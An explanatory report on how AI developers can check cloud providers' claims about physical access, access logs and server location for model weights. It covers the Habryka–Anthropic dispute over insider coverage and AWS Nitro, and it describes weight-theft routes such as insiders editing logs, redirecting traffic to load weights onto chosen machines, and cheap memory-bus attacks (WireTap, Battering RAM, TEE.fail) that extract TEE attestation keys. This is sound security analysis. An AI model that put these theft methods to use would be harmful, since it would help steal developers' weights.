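# Verifying a cloud provider's claims about physical access, access logs and server location

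## What a hosting provider tells a model developer

Developers of large AI models often run them on servers rented from a cloud provider. The provider owns or operates the data centre, guards it and keeps the records of who enters. It tells the developer how it protects the machines, including who may enter the building, roughly where the building is and what the logs record. The developer can check some of these claims remotely, using cryptography or by timing signals, but for much of the rest it relies on the word of the provider or an auditor.

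### Model weights

A neural network consists of an architecture, which is a layout of mathematical operations, and a very large set of numbers that those operations use. Training sets these numbers, which are called the model's weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

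Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, as well as the research and data collection. The thief still needs the architecture, but RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from their structure. The thief also needs computers to run the model. In 2024, running it cost an estimated less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the amount spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

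A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing, and nobody can recall a copy that has got out. The thief can run it without the monitoring and restrictions that the developer applies to its own service. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Weights are a file, which makes them easier to guard than research know-how but also easier to take whole. Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, and nobody can isolate it as a single digital object.

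Encryption protects the weight file in storage and on the network, but protecting it during use is harder. During inference, when the model produces an answer, a processor multiplies the user's input by the weights, so it needs them decrypted. Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for calculating on data without decrypting it, was not yet practical at the speed and scale of AI inference in June 2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A developer with many users therefore keeps usable weights loaded on all the machines that answer them. If a model is too big for one accelerator (a processor built for AI work), several accelerators together hold a complete copy. A single badly protected copy can expose the weights even if all the others are well protected.

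### Who controls what, and what the developer sees

The data centres behind advanced models house tens of thousands of accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes the common practice of renting computing power to the large upfront cost of such data centres and to economies of scale. A developer can rent virtual machines, accelerators and storage and build its own service on them, or the provider can run the inference service itself and sell access to the model, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI.

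When a customer rents virtual machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for everything from the host operating system and the virtualization layer down to the physical security of the building. The virtualization layer, or hypervisor, is the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. The customer manages the guest operating system inside its virtual machine and whatever runs on top. AWS lists physical controls among those a customer "fully inherits", which means the customer has no part in running them.

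AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes those controls. Employees apply for entry with a business reason, and approval covers a particular layer of the building for a limited time. Staff escort visitors. Each person must pass multi-factor authentication to enter a server room and use a badge again to leave, and an alarm sounds if someone forces the door or holds it open. Cameras record the access points to server rooms, and AWS keeps logs of physical access. The document explains these procedures in detail but doesn't report what happened on a particular night or to a particular server.

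| Part of the arrangement | Who controls it | What AWS offers the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Building | AWS | The general area; a digital tour |
| Badge system and entry records | AWS | A description of the procedure; auditors' reports on the controls |
| Cameras and footage | AWS | A description; external auditors may review footage |
| Physical servers and hypervisor | AWS | Use of a virtual machine; signed evidence about its software, on hardware that supports this |
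| Guest operating system, application, model | Developer | Full control |
| Log of AWS support staff's use of customer-account permissions | AWS writes it | Entries in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log |

AWS logs every use of its dedicated support roles in CloudTrail, and the customer can disable those roles. These logs cover only actions taken through the account system, so they don't record a technician opening the server's case.

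Customers get less information about location. AWS keeps the sites of its data centres "strictly confidential" and says that only employees and contractors with an approved need to be on site learn the address. Customers can infer a general area from the name of a region, and one of the audit reports adds some detail. AWS also refuses to give customers tours, saying that a visit would give a third party physical access to other customers' machines. Both rules are sensible precautions against burglars and spies, but they also rule out the simplest check a customer could make, which is visiting the site.

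The provider may not own the building. Google designs and builds its own data centres but also places some servers in sites that other companies run, where it adds its own cameras, biometric readers and metal detectors on top of the operator's security. Two companies then keep records of the same doors, but a developer that rents from Google deals only with Google.

Large providers also build models that compete with their customers'. Google trains the Gemini models and sells computing capacity to Anthropic. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* notes that Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a major provider of its inference. Heim and colleagues report that by 2024 ties of this kind had drawn an inquiry from the US Federal Trade Commission and an investigation by the UK's competition authority. A provider that controls physical access to the servers may therefore have a use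 for the model weights stored on them, though none of this is evidence that a provider has misused its position, and an investor has its own reasons to keep the weights safe.

### Three claims, each with two halves

A provider's claims about its physical security cover who physically reached a server, where the server is, and what the logs record. Each claim can be inaccurate, meaning that something the provider recorded is false, or incomplete, meaning that something is missing.

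A provider's record of physical access might show one technician in a server room between 02:10 and 02:40. The record is accurate if the person who entered was that technician and not someone using a borrowed badge. It is complete if nobody else came in during that half hour, whether by following the technician through the door or by using an exit that has no badge reader. Even an accurate and complete record does not show which servers the technician touched, and a room may hold hundreds.

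A claim about server location is accurate if the machine that answers the developer is where the provider says it is. The claim is complete if no other copy of the weights is running or stored on a backup drive elsewhere. Confirming the location of every server the developer knows about would not reveal whether there are others.

A provider makes claims about its logs and also uses them as the main evidence for its claims about physical access, so a fault in the logs can undermine both. A log is accurate if it contains only events that happened, with the right names and times, and complete if it contains every event of the kind it covers. Entries can be missing because someone deleted them, someone switched off the recording, or the designers never provided for that kind of event.

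An access log's completeness is usually harder to establish than its accuracy. A developer can test accuracy by comparing an entry with another source, such as camera footage from the same minute. The only way to find a missing entry is to compare the log's totals with those of a second, independently made record of the same events. AWS requires people to badge out as well as in, which provides a somewhat similar check because an exit without an entry points to a missing record. But AWS runs both readers, so the comparison helps AWS much more than it helps a customer who suspects AWS.

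### Two adversaries

An outsider has no authority at the provider and has to break in or impersonate someone who has it. This could be a burglar with a cloned badge, a hacker in the provider's network, or a fraudster who sends the developer false evidence in the provider's name. A provider insider is an employee, contractor or executive who can reach the provider's servers or the records about them. It is not obvious whether a developer's own promises about "insiders" cover these people. Habryka, a critic of Anthropic's security commitments, disputed the point with Anthropic staff in 2025.

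A check can work against an outsider and fail against an insider, or the reverse. If the provider sends the developer a digitally signed monthly list of everyone who entered the server room, an outsider without the signing key cannot forge it, but an insider who controls the key can leave a name off and still produce a valid signature. If the developer instead receives a copy of each entry as the system writes it, an insider cannot later change the provider's log without creating a mismatch with the developer's copy. But an outsider who enters with a stolen badge will appear in both copies under the badge owner's name.

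Google requires an engineer to get a second authorised engineer's approval for sensitive operations. This two-person rule stops an insider who acts alone, but it offers less protection against a manager who can instruct both engineers or decide who is authorised.

An outside attacker can also recruit or place insiders at the provider. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to steal weights. A guard who takes a bribe counts as a provider insider from then on, whoever is paying. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed much more about the feasibility of physical break-ins and bribery than about the feasibility of ordinary hacking.

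RAND also grades the protection of weights by the attackers it can likely stop. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most opportunistic professionals. SL3 extends to criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 to most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 to most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The physical measures increase with the level: visitor logs at SL2, routine sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3, meticulous logging of all access at SL4, and supervision of everyone who enters at SL5. From SL4 up, RAND also calls for confidential computing, which protects weights in hardware while a processor uses them.

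### The technical vocabulary

Confidential computing and most other remote checks rest on a few building blocks.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. A developer that keeps the hash of a log can therefore detect later changes to the log, but can't use the hash to tell whether the log was accurate originally.

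The signer produces a *digital signature* with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made for that exact piece of data. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not that the signed statement is true or that the key was still under its owner's control.

A *nonce* is a random number used only once. The person making a check sends a new nonce and requires the signed answer to contain it, which proves that the answer was not recorded earlier. However, a machine that would fail the check can still forward the question to one that would pass and return that machine's reply.

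A signature check depends on trusting the key that made the signature. Often a second key has signed the first, and a third may have signed the second. The chain ends at a *root of trust*, a key holder or component whose honesty has to be assumed because the check cannot test it. In Google's servers, this is Titan, a security chip that Google designed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that a cloud provider has to guarantee to its customers that the root's private key has not leaked and that the hardware measures correctly. If the provider itself is under suspicion, that guarantee is no more reliable than its other statements, unless the root belongs to someone else.

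A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a security chip that keeps a record of how a machine started. As the machine boots, it hashes successive pieces of software, from the low-level start-up code to the operating system, and the chip stores the results, called measurements. Changing a piece of software changes its measurement. The chip can then sign the measurements.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operating system or hypervisor cannot read it. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program run. A rented virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine.

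*Remote attestation* combines these parts. The developer, or a key server acting for it, sends a nonce to the rented machine. The hardware returns a signed document containing the nonce, the measurements of the software and a temporary public key that the TEE has just created. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the root of trust and compares the measurements with those of the program the developer approved. If everything matches, it encrypts the key that decrypts the weights with the temporary public key and sends it, so that only the program inside the TEE can recover it.

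If the scheme works, the provider can host a model whose weights its administrators cannot read. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes such a deployment on NVIDIA accelerators. The design aims to keep weights from anyone with privileged access to the host, the storage or the data centre who works through "normal platform control". The document lists physical attack among the threats the design does not cover, and researchers have defeated the memory encryption of processors with TEEs in laboratory demonstrations on machines in their possession.

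## Why an assurance that cannot be checked is weak evidence

Suppose a developer asks its cloud provider whether anyone has had undisclosed access to the servers that hold its model weights, and the provider says nobody has. How much this tells the developer depends on how likely the provider was to answer differently if somebody had. An honest provider will give this answer if there was no access, but also if a technician copied a disk and told nobody, and a dishonest provider will give it to hide access it knows about.

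### What a denial is worth in numbers

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. For a provider's assurance that nobody accessed a server, this is the probability that the provider would give the assurance if someone had accessed it, divided by the probability that it would do so if nobody had. A ratio close to 1 should barely change anyone's mind.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 hosting arrangements, or 2%, involve undisclosed access. All 9,800 providers without such access say "no access", and so do 190 of the other 200. A developer that hears this denial is therefore dealing with one of 9,990 providers, of which 190 have undisclosed access. The denial has lowered the chance of access only from 2% to about 1.9%.

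Now suppose the developer has a check that detects such access 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. It misses 20 of the 200 cases, so if it finds nothing, the chance of access falls to 20 in 9,820, or about 0.2%.

| What the developer learns | Cases with access that fit | Clean cases that fit | Chance of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| A denial, from a provider that would deny access 95% of the time | 190 | 9,800 | 1.9% |
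| A denial, from a provider that would deny access 40% of the time | 80 | 9,800 | 0.8% |
| An all-clear from a check that exposes 90% of cases | 20 | 9,800 | 0.2% |
| An all-clear from a check that exposes 10% of cases | 180 | 9,800 | 1.8% |

The 95% figure does not mean that most providers lie. The person who signs the denial may believe it, because whoever opened the server may have hidden the access from the company too. To admit access, a provider must discover it and decide to tell the customer. A provider that monitors its staff closely and has a record of reporting its own failures might do both in 60% of cases, which would make its denial considerably stronger evidence.

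A check's success rate also depends on the adversary. A door log might expose 90% of burglaries but only 10% of entries by an executive who can have the log edited. If the concern is that executive, a clean log leaves the chance of access at 1.8%, barely lower than after a denial alone.

Repeating a denial adds very little evidence, because a provider that denied access in January will deny it in February for the same reasons, whether or not the denial is true. Ten denials would bring the chance down to about 1.2% if each were an independent test.

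Real checks also raise false alarms. If the 90% check also flagged 5% of the clean cases, there would be 490 false alarms and 180 real ones. An all-clear would still be about as reassuring as before, but only 27% of alarms would indicate actual access, so the developer would need some way to investigate them.

### Habryka's argument about Claude

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) raised this problem about Anthropic. It was posted that November on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, and concerns the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how Anthropic will manage catastrophic risks from its models.

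Habryka began with version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was then in force. For models that required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Under the policy, those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, internal employees and corporate espionage teams.

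Anthropic excluded attacks by "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access. It also excluded attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and by about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws.

Habryka argued that none of these exclusions covers a cloud provider. Everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. An espionage team that can walk into its own company's data centre does not need undiscovered software flaws. He also doubted that the list of ten non-state groups could stop at ten if it included Amazon and Google, because other organisations have as much hacking capacity.

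Habryka then inferred that copies of Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would host Claude too. The inference is reasonable, but a list of regions doesn't show which buildings hold the copies.

Habryka thought it "quite unlikely" that Anthropic has access to the providers' cameras, or to tamper-proof records of who physically reached the machines. Even if it has both, he wrote, it could do little to confirm where the servers are, what the cameras cover or whether the logs are accurate. A camera feed may show a row of racks without showing which of them runs Claude, and the provider decides where the cameras point. The entry log for one room may be perfect while the weights are in another. Habryka suggested that a team could make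 small changes to the logs, or redirect network traffic when a new copy of the model starts up, so that the weights load onto a machine the team chose.

From this, Habryka concluded that a senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team practically unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights, and he believed a competent team could then extract them. If so, Anthropic was not protected against a kind of attacker on its own list and was in breach of its policy. He objected that Anthropic had promised something incompatible with what it was doing, though he did not think the hosting arrangement was especially reckless.

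Several of these steps are guesses. Habryka had not seen Anthropic's contracts, and a customer of Anthropic's size may have negotiated access that ordinary customers can't get. But his point about the limits of such access doesn't depend on that guess, because if the provider supplies the camera feed, the log and the map of which server is where, an insider there with enough authority can falsify all of them together.

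### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. His reply is better evidence than an anonymous denial, because a named officer made the claim in public, where colleagues who knew otherwise could see it.

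But Clinton vouched for a standard, and the dispute was about which attackers that standard covers. Habryka asked whether Clinton meant that none of the three providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 revision, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. If executives at a provider count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could apply its ASL-3 protections in every cloud without covering the people Habryka was worried about.

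Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, defended that reading at greater length. He took "insider" to include people with authorised access who work for other companies, citing a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. He considered this a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons wherever they work. The company also has its own interest in keeping the group small and well vetted.

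Karnofsky also doubted the motive. He did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives were likely to approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. His main concern at this level of capability was terrorism by individuals or small groups, and he did not think a theft by a cloud company would add much to that risk. This is a good reason to leave commercial rivals out of a policy on catastrophic risk, but it has no bearing on whether they could take the weights. Habryka agreed that leaving them out would be fine if Anthropic said so clearly.

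Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people counted as sophisticated insiders. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought that most of the people covered would be at Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. But Anthropic's definition refers to access to the *systems* that process weights, which a data centre manager can have without permission to access the weights themselves. When Habryka pointed this out, Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy was worded this way.

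Karnofsky understands "sophisticated insider" more narrowly, so that it excludes a provider's technician or manager who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights. He accepted that Anthropic's promise of protection therefore applies to an attack by such a person. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against these people, though he said the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Another commenter supported the same conclusion by citing AWS's Nitro System, a server design that AWS says gives its staff no way to reach customer data. Habryka still thought the protection unlikely, and the exchange ended without agreement.

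In the thread, Karnofsky first called Habryka's scenario out of scope, then said that at least part of it was in scope and that Anthropic was protected against it. He said openly that he was unsure about the wording, so there is no reason to think he was being evasive. But anyone relying on the original assurance would not have known which position it expressed.

Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft has an espionage team capable of this kind of work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider it worth the risk to attempt such a theft from a competing organisation within the next year. These are personal guesses, and he gave no data or calculation for them. The 6% is for willingness to attempt a theft from any competitor, not for the chance that someone has taken Claude's weights, so it can't replace the 2% in the example above.

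### Anthropic's policy since the exchange

Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification in the next version of the policy. He then led the development of version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. The latest revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 8, 2026), does not define "insider" or mention cloud providers.

Version 3.4 also lacks the list of attackers that Habryka quoted, which included corporate espionage teams. According to a passage that Habryka reproduced, version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Version 3.4 has no equivalent requirement. Its closest provision makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, responsible for "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment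 partnerships) for consistency with this policy". Those contracts would presumably include an agreement with a cloud provider to host Claude.

Anthropic now writes, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", and adds that these include "a number of noteworthy security controls". The policy's changelog still gives the reasons for the May 2025 exclusion, including that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model makes little difference to the level of risk. This wording favours Habryka's reading of "insider". The argument is plausible for Anthropic's own staff, but weaker if the group also includes data centre staff at three other companies.

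Anthropic also uses the word "insiders" in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It recommends that, once AI can automate research and development, a developer be able to argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" will not gain significant help in causing catastrophic harm. The insiders it then names are a company's employees and contractors, up to its chief executive.

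Under the same recommendations, rival developers that are subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This implies that a rival outside such a regime might be a threat, which is close to Habryka's argument. But Anthropic offers this as advice for a future level of capability, not as a description of its current defences.

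*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. But Anthropic did turn RAND's second-highest security level, SL4, into an industry-wide recommendation, and it removed references to an ASL-4 security standard from the policy. Clinton had referred to that standard three months earlier in his reply to Habryka, when he said that Anthropic would eventually "do so for ASL-4+", apparently meaning that it would extend those stronger protections to its cloud environments.

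Habryka's accusation of a breach doesn't apply to the current policy, because the policy no longer includes the commitment he relied on. The revisions give an outsider no new information about whether a provider could take the weights.

### Reputation, contracts and the cost of a scandal

A developer has reasons to trust a large provider even without a way to check its statements. Businesses give cloud companies sensitive data, and news that a provider had stolen from one customer would alarm the rest. Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, thought the risk to Microsoft's market value far exceeded anything it could gain from such a theft. He added that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and would send executives to prison.

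Habryka agreed that it would be a scandal on roughly the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But he took that case as evidence that executives under enough pressure sometimes commit crimes with ruinous consequences. As far as he could tell, Volkswagen had much less to gain than Microsoft would.

Reputation works best as a safeguard when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and would gain little from a single betrayal, but stealing weights could bring a very large gain at once. Habryka imagined a situation in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing a competitor's weights makes that 10% more likely. If that means ten percentage points, the expected gain is 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of detection, the theft pays unless exposure would cost the company more than 30% of its value. With a 50% chance, that threshold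 falls to 6%.

These figures are hypothetical, and they leave out the prison sentence, which would probably deter an executive more than a fall in the share price. But they do show that the deterrent effect of a scandal depends on the chance of detection. A developer that skips checks because a scandal would be so damaging makes detection less likely, which weakens the deterrent it relies on.

Copying leaves the original weights in place, so the chance of detecting a theft may well be low. A low detection rate would also make a provider's clean record weaker evidence that it has never stolen weights. If victims discovered only one theft in ten, a provider that had stolen once would still have a clean record 90% of the time.

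A known gap in another safeguard shows how long a problem can stay out of public view. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

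The case did not involve stolen weights, but Clinton gave his assurance about "all" deployment environments during those eleven months. He was answering a question about cloud security, and a feedback platform may not count as a deployment environment, so the assurance may have been accurate. But nobody outside the company could have learned of the gap from it. Anthropic disclosed the figures in its own report, and its willingness to publish its failures gives outsiders more reason to believe its other statements.

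A provider's concern for its reputation gives it a reason to prevent thefts by its employees, but also to conceal any it discovers, because telling the customer would cause much the same scandal as having the theft exposed. The company's reputation also may not deter the employee, who keeps the money from the theft while the company bears most of the damage.

Contracts can change some of these incentives. Anthropic says vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. A contract can also require a provider to report breaches and make concealing a breach more expensive than disclosing it. But the developer can enforce such terms only if the provider or someone else tells it about the breach.

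Secrecy about security makes all this harder to judge from outside. Companies have good reason for it, because a detailed account of their defences would help an attacker, and Habryka acknowledged the difficulty. Anthropic kept its 2024 outline of planned ASL-3 controls general for this reason. The outline includes regular audits of Anthropic's cloud environments to find configuration mistakes, and sweeps of physical premises for intruders and listening devices, but it does not mention the cloud providers' own staff.

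Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a short appendix on the security of model weights. The table of contents lists the appendix before it only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what it is about. Anthropic's current policy includes details about the organisations it works with among its examples of what it may redact from these reports. The public is therefore unlikely to learn much about its arrangements with cloud providers, whether they are strong or weak.

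Anthropic may know much more than the public does. A provider gives assurances to Anthropic, which then gives assurances to everyone else. Habryka could assess only what Anthropic said publicly, so his not knowing of any access to cameras or logs is weak evidence that Anthropic has none.

Confidential review by outsiders could help the public judge Anthropic's own part in these assurances. The current policy requires Anthropic to give an external reviewer a nearly unredacted Risk Report if the public version has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect Anthropic directors, can also request a review. Otherwise, as Williams and Freund observe of version 3.0, the public depends largely on Anthropic's reports about itself. Even an external reviewer would be reading Anthropic's account of its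 providers, because the policy gives reviewers no right to enter a provider's data centre or inspect its logs.

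## What physical access to a running server makes possible

Habryka's argument assumes that anyone with physical access to a running server can extract the model weights. AWS's description of its servers suggests otherwise. If the design hides a server's contents from everyone at the provider, including a technician standing beside it, a developer has little reason to worry about door logs, camera angles or who was in the room.

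### AWS's claim that its staff have no access

AWS bases its claim on Nitro, the custom hardware and software that runs its modern virtual machines. On a typical commercial server, the hypervisor gives administrators full access to the system. AWS moved networking, storage and control of the server onto separate cards of its own design and reduced the hypervisor to a small program that nobody can log in to. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice-president Liguori writes that no person or service from AWS can access data in use on these machines. Staff doing maintenance choose from a limited set of commands. AWS authenticates and logs each command, and none can return customer data.

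The claim also covers the hardware that AI developers rent. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS says its employees have no mechanism to access data that customers send to GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator) or to AWS's own AI chips. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) repeats the claim and notes that AWS has written the restriction into its service terms. It also says that Nitro's security chip protects against "physical attacks", without specifying which.

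A system with no command that reveals the data is a much better safeguard than a rule that forbids staff to look, because a bribed engineer can break a rule. It also protects against a manager who can order two engineers to approve each other's requests, since no request would reveal the data.

In 2026 AWS strengthened the software further by adding a new part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. Saidi describes it in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, and it is available on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. AWS engineers have proved mathematically that its code does not let an unauthorised party read or change a virtual machine's private data. The proof is 330,000 lines long, by Wilson's count, and so far covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware behaves correctly. Even if the proof is correct, someone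 who attaches a device to the circuit board can violate that assumption.

### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS cites a review by NCC Group, a British security consultancy, as independent confirmation of its claims. AWS commissioned the review in late 2022. NCC Group assessed seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host server, that AWS always logs administrative access, and that host servers run only tested and signed software. It concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven.

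Redford and Kuan (2023) based this conclusion on interviews with several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and on AWS's design documents, according to the French edition of the report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*. They did no hands-on testing, and they state that NCC Group cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it or confirm that AWS built the system as designed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite this review as third-party verification of how AWS implements its restrictions on operators, which is more than NCC Group claimed.

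The review did not assess the physical environment, the physical security controls, or the code of the hypervisor and the Nitro cards. Redford and Kuan considered the secure start-up process, but they did not analyse its security against an attacker with physical access, which they either left to another study or excluded altogether. Their report is therefore good evidence that AWS's design removes the ordinary administrative routes to customer data, but it provides no evidence either way about what a person who opens the server's case could do.

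AWS limits how many machines an operator can affect in a given period, and NCC Group judged that a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. This is less reassuring for a model developer than for most customers, who can tolerate losing a few machines. A few machines might hold a complete copy of the model's weights, which an attacker could steal if they found a way to read the data.

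*Nitro System security in context* includes strict control of physical access, at the perimeter and at building entrances, among the protections around AWS's Nitro System, so AWS does not present Nitro as a replacement for guards.

### What encrypted memory protects

A TEE protects more than removing the login does, because it encrypts the data an intruder would find in memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a separation of roles in which a cloud provider runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. If the manufacturer's protection works, the developer doesn't have to trust the provider with the weights.

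A processor works on unencrypted data inside its chip, but most of a program's data sits in separate memory chips. In a server with a TEE, the processor encrypts data before sending it to those chips and decrypts it when it comes back. The encryption key stays inside the processor, where software cannot read it. An administrator who copies the memory, or a thief who pulls out a memory module, gets only encrypted data.

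Accelerators are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have a TEE of their own and keep decrypted weights in their private memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to get the weights there. The accelerator can obtain the decryption key directly, or the main processor can decrypt the weights in its own TEE and re-encrypt them for the accelerator. In the second case, a weakness in the main processor's TEE can expose the weights even if the accelerator is secure.

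The other approach connects an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE. The weights then travel unencrypted between the two, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this arrangement "is not airtight". Their paper also does not cover the connections between accelerators, although a very large model needs several working together.

### Releasing the weights only to attested machines

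Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a system they call confidential inference, in which the weights stay encrypted in storage. A key server releases the decryption key only to a program that has passed remote attestation. That program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so the developer and the provider can both inspect its source code. Each can also build the program independently and check that the results match, to make sure nobody has added a hidden function for copying the weights.

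Whether this protects the weights from the provider depends on who controls the key server. The easiest choice is the provider's own key-management service, but the provider can reach that service physically and over the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. A developer can avoid this by running the key server on its own machine, though it then has to secure that machine and write software that checks attestations correctly. The developer can also run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Their paper interprets RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements as effectively demanding this last arrangement.

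Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the decryption key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A developer that runs the key server also keeps this log, so it has at least one record that the provider's staff cannot edit. A key release when the developer had not started a new machine would be a warning sign.

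All of this is a reference design from June 2025. AWS, Google and Microsoft sell products that provide parts of it, and the paper points to an example project and some exploratory work. Anthropic co-wrote the design, but that is not evidence that it serves Claude this way, and the paper doesn't state that it does.

The paper also repeats RAND's condition that the TEE must include protections against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5. Later in 2025, researchers showed that the available processors had little such protection.

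### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, two academic teams published three attacks on TEEs, each using a device placed on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and, about a month later, TEE.fail. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The two teams worked independently and published their first papers within days of each other (Kaspersky, *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*).

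The attacked processors use three TEE technologies. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP (a version of SEV) protect a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Intel with SGX | Intel with SGX, AMD with SEV | Intel with SGX or TDX, AMD with SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
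| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | $50 to $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the team obtained | Intel attestation key | Ability to read and change SGX-protected memory | Intel attestation key; signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD |

Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, gives a cost range of $50 to $1,000 for the two DDR4 attacks together. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier research had put the cost of observing memory traffic at around $170,000. They did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and consider the attack within reach of hobbyists.

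Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to these processors' use of deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data but can recognise when it repeats, and in some calculations the repetitions reveal a secret. Intel's earlier desktop processors did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte. A program that loads a large model needs far more than 512 megabytes, so the older design would have been little use for it.

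*TEE.fail* reports the theft of keys, not of a language model's weights. Copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights through such a device would probably be harder, but an attacker with the right key may not need to.

WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual. The technician in the earlier example spent half an hour in the server room, which by this estimate is long enough for TEE.fail. However, Chuang and colleagues also controlled the server's operating system, which a visiting technician might not. Gaining that control would presumably be harder on AWS because Nitro has no administrator login, but the researchers didn't test this.

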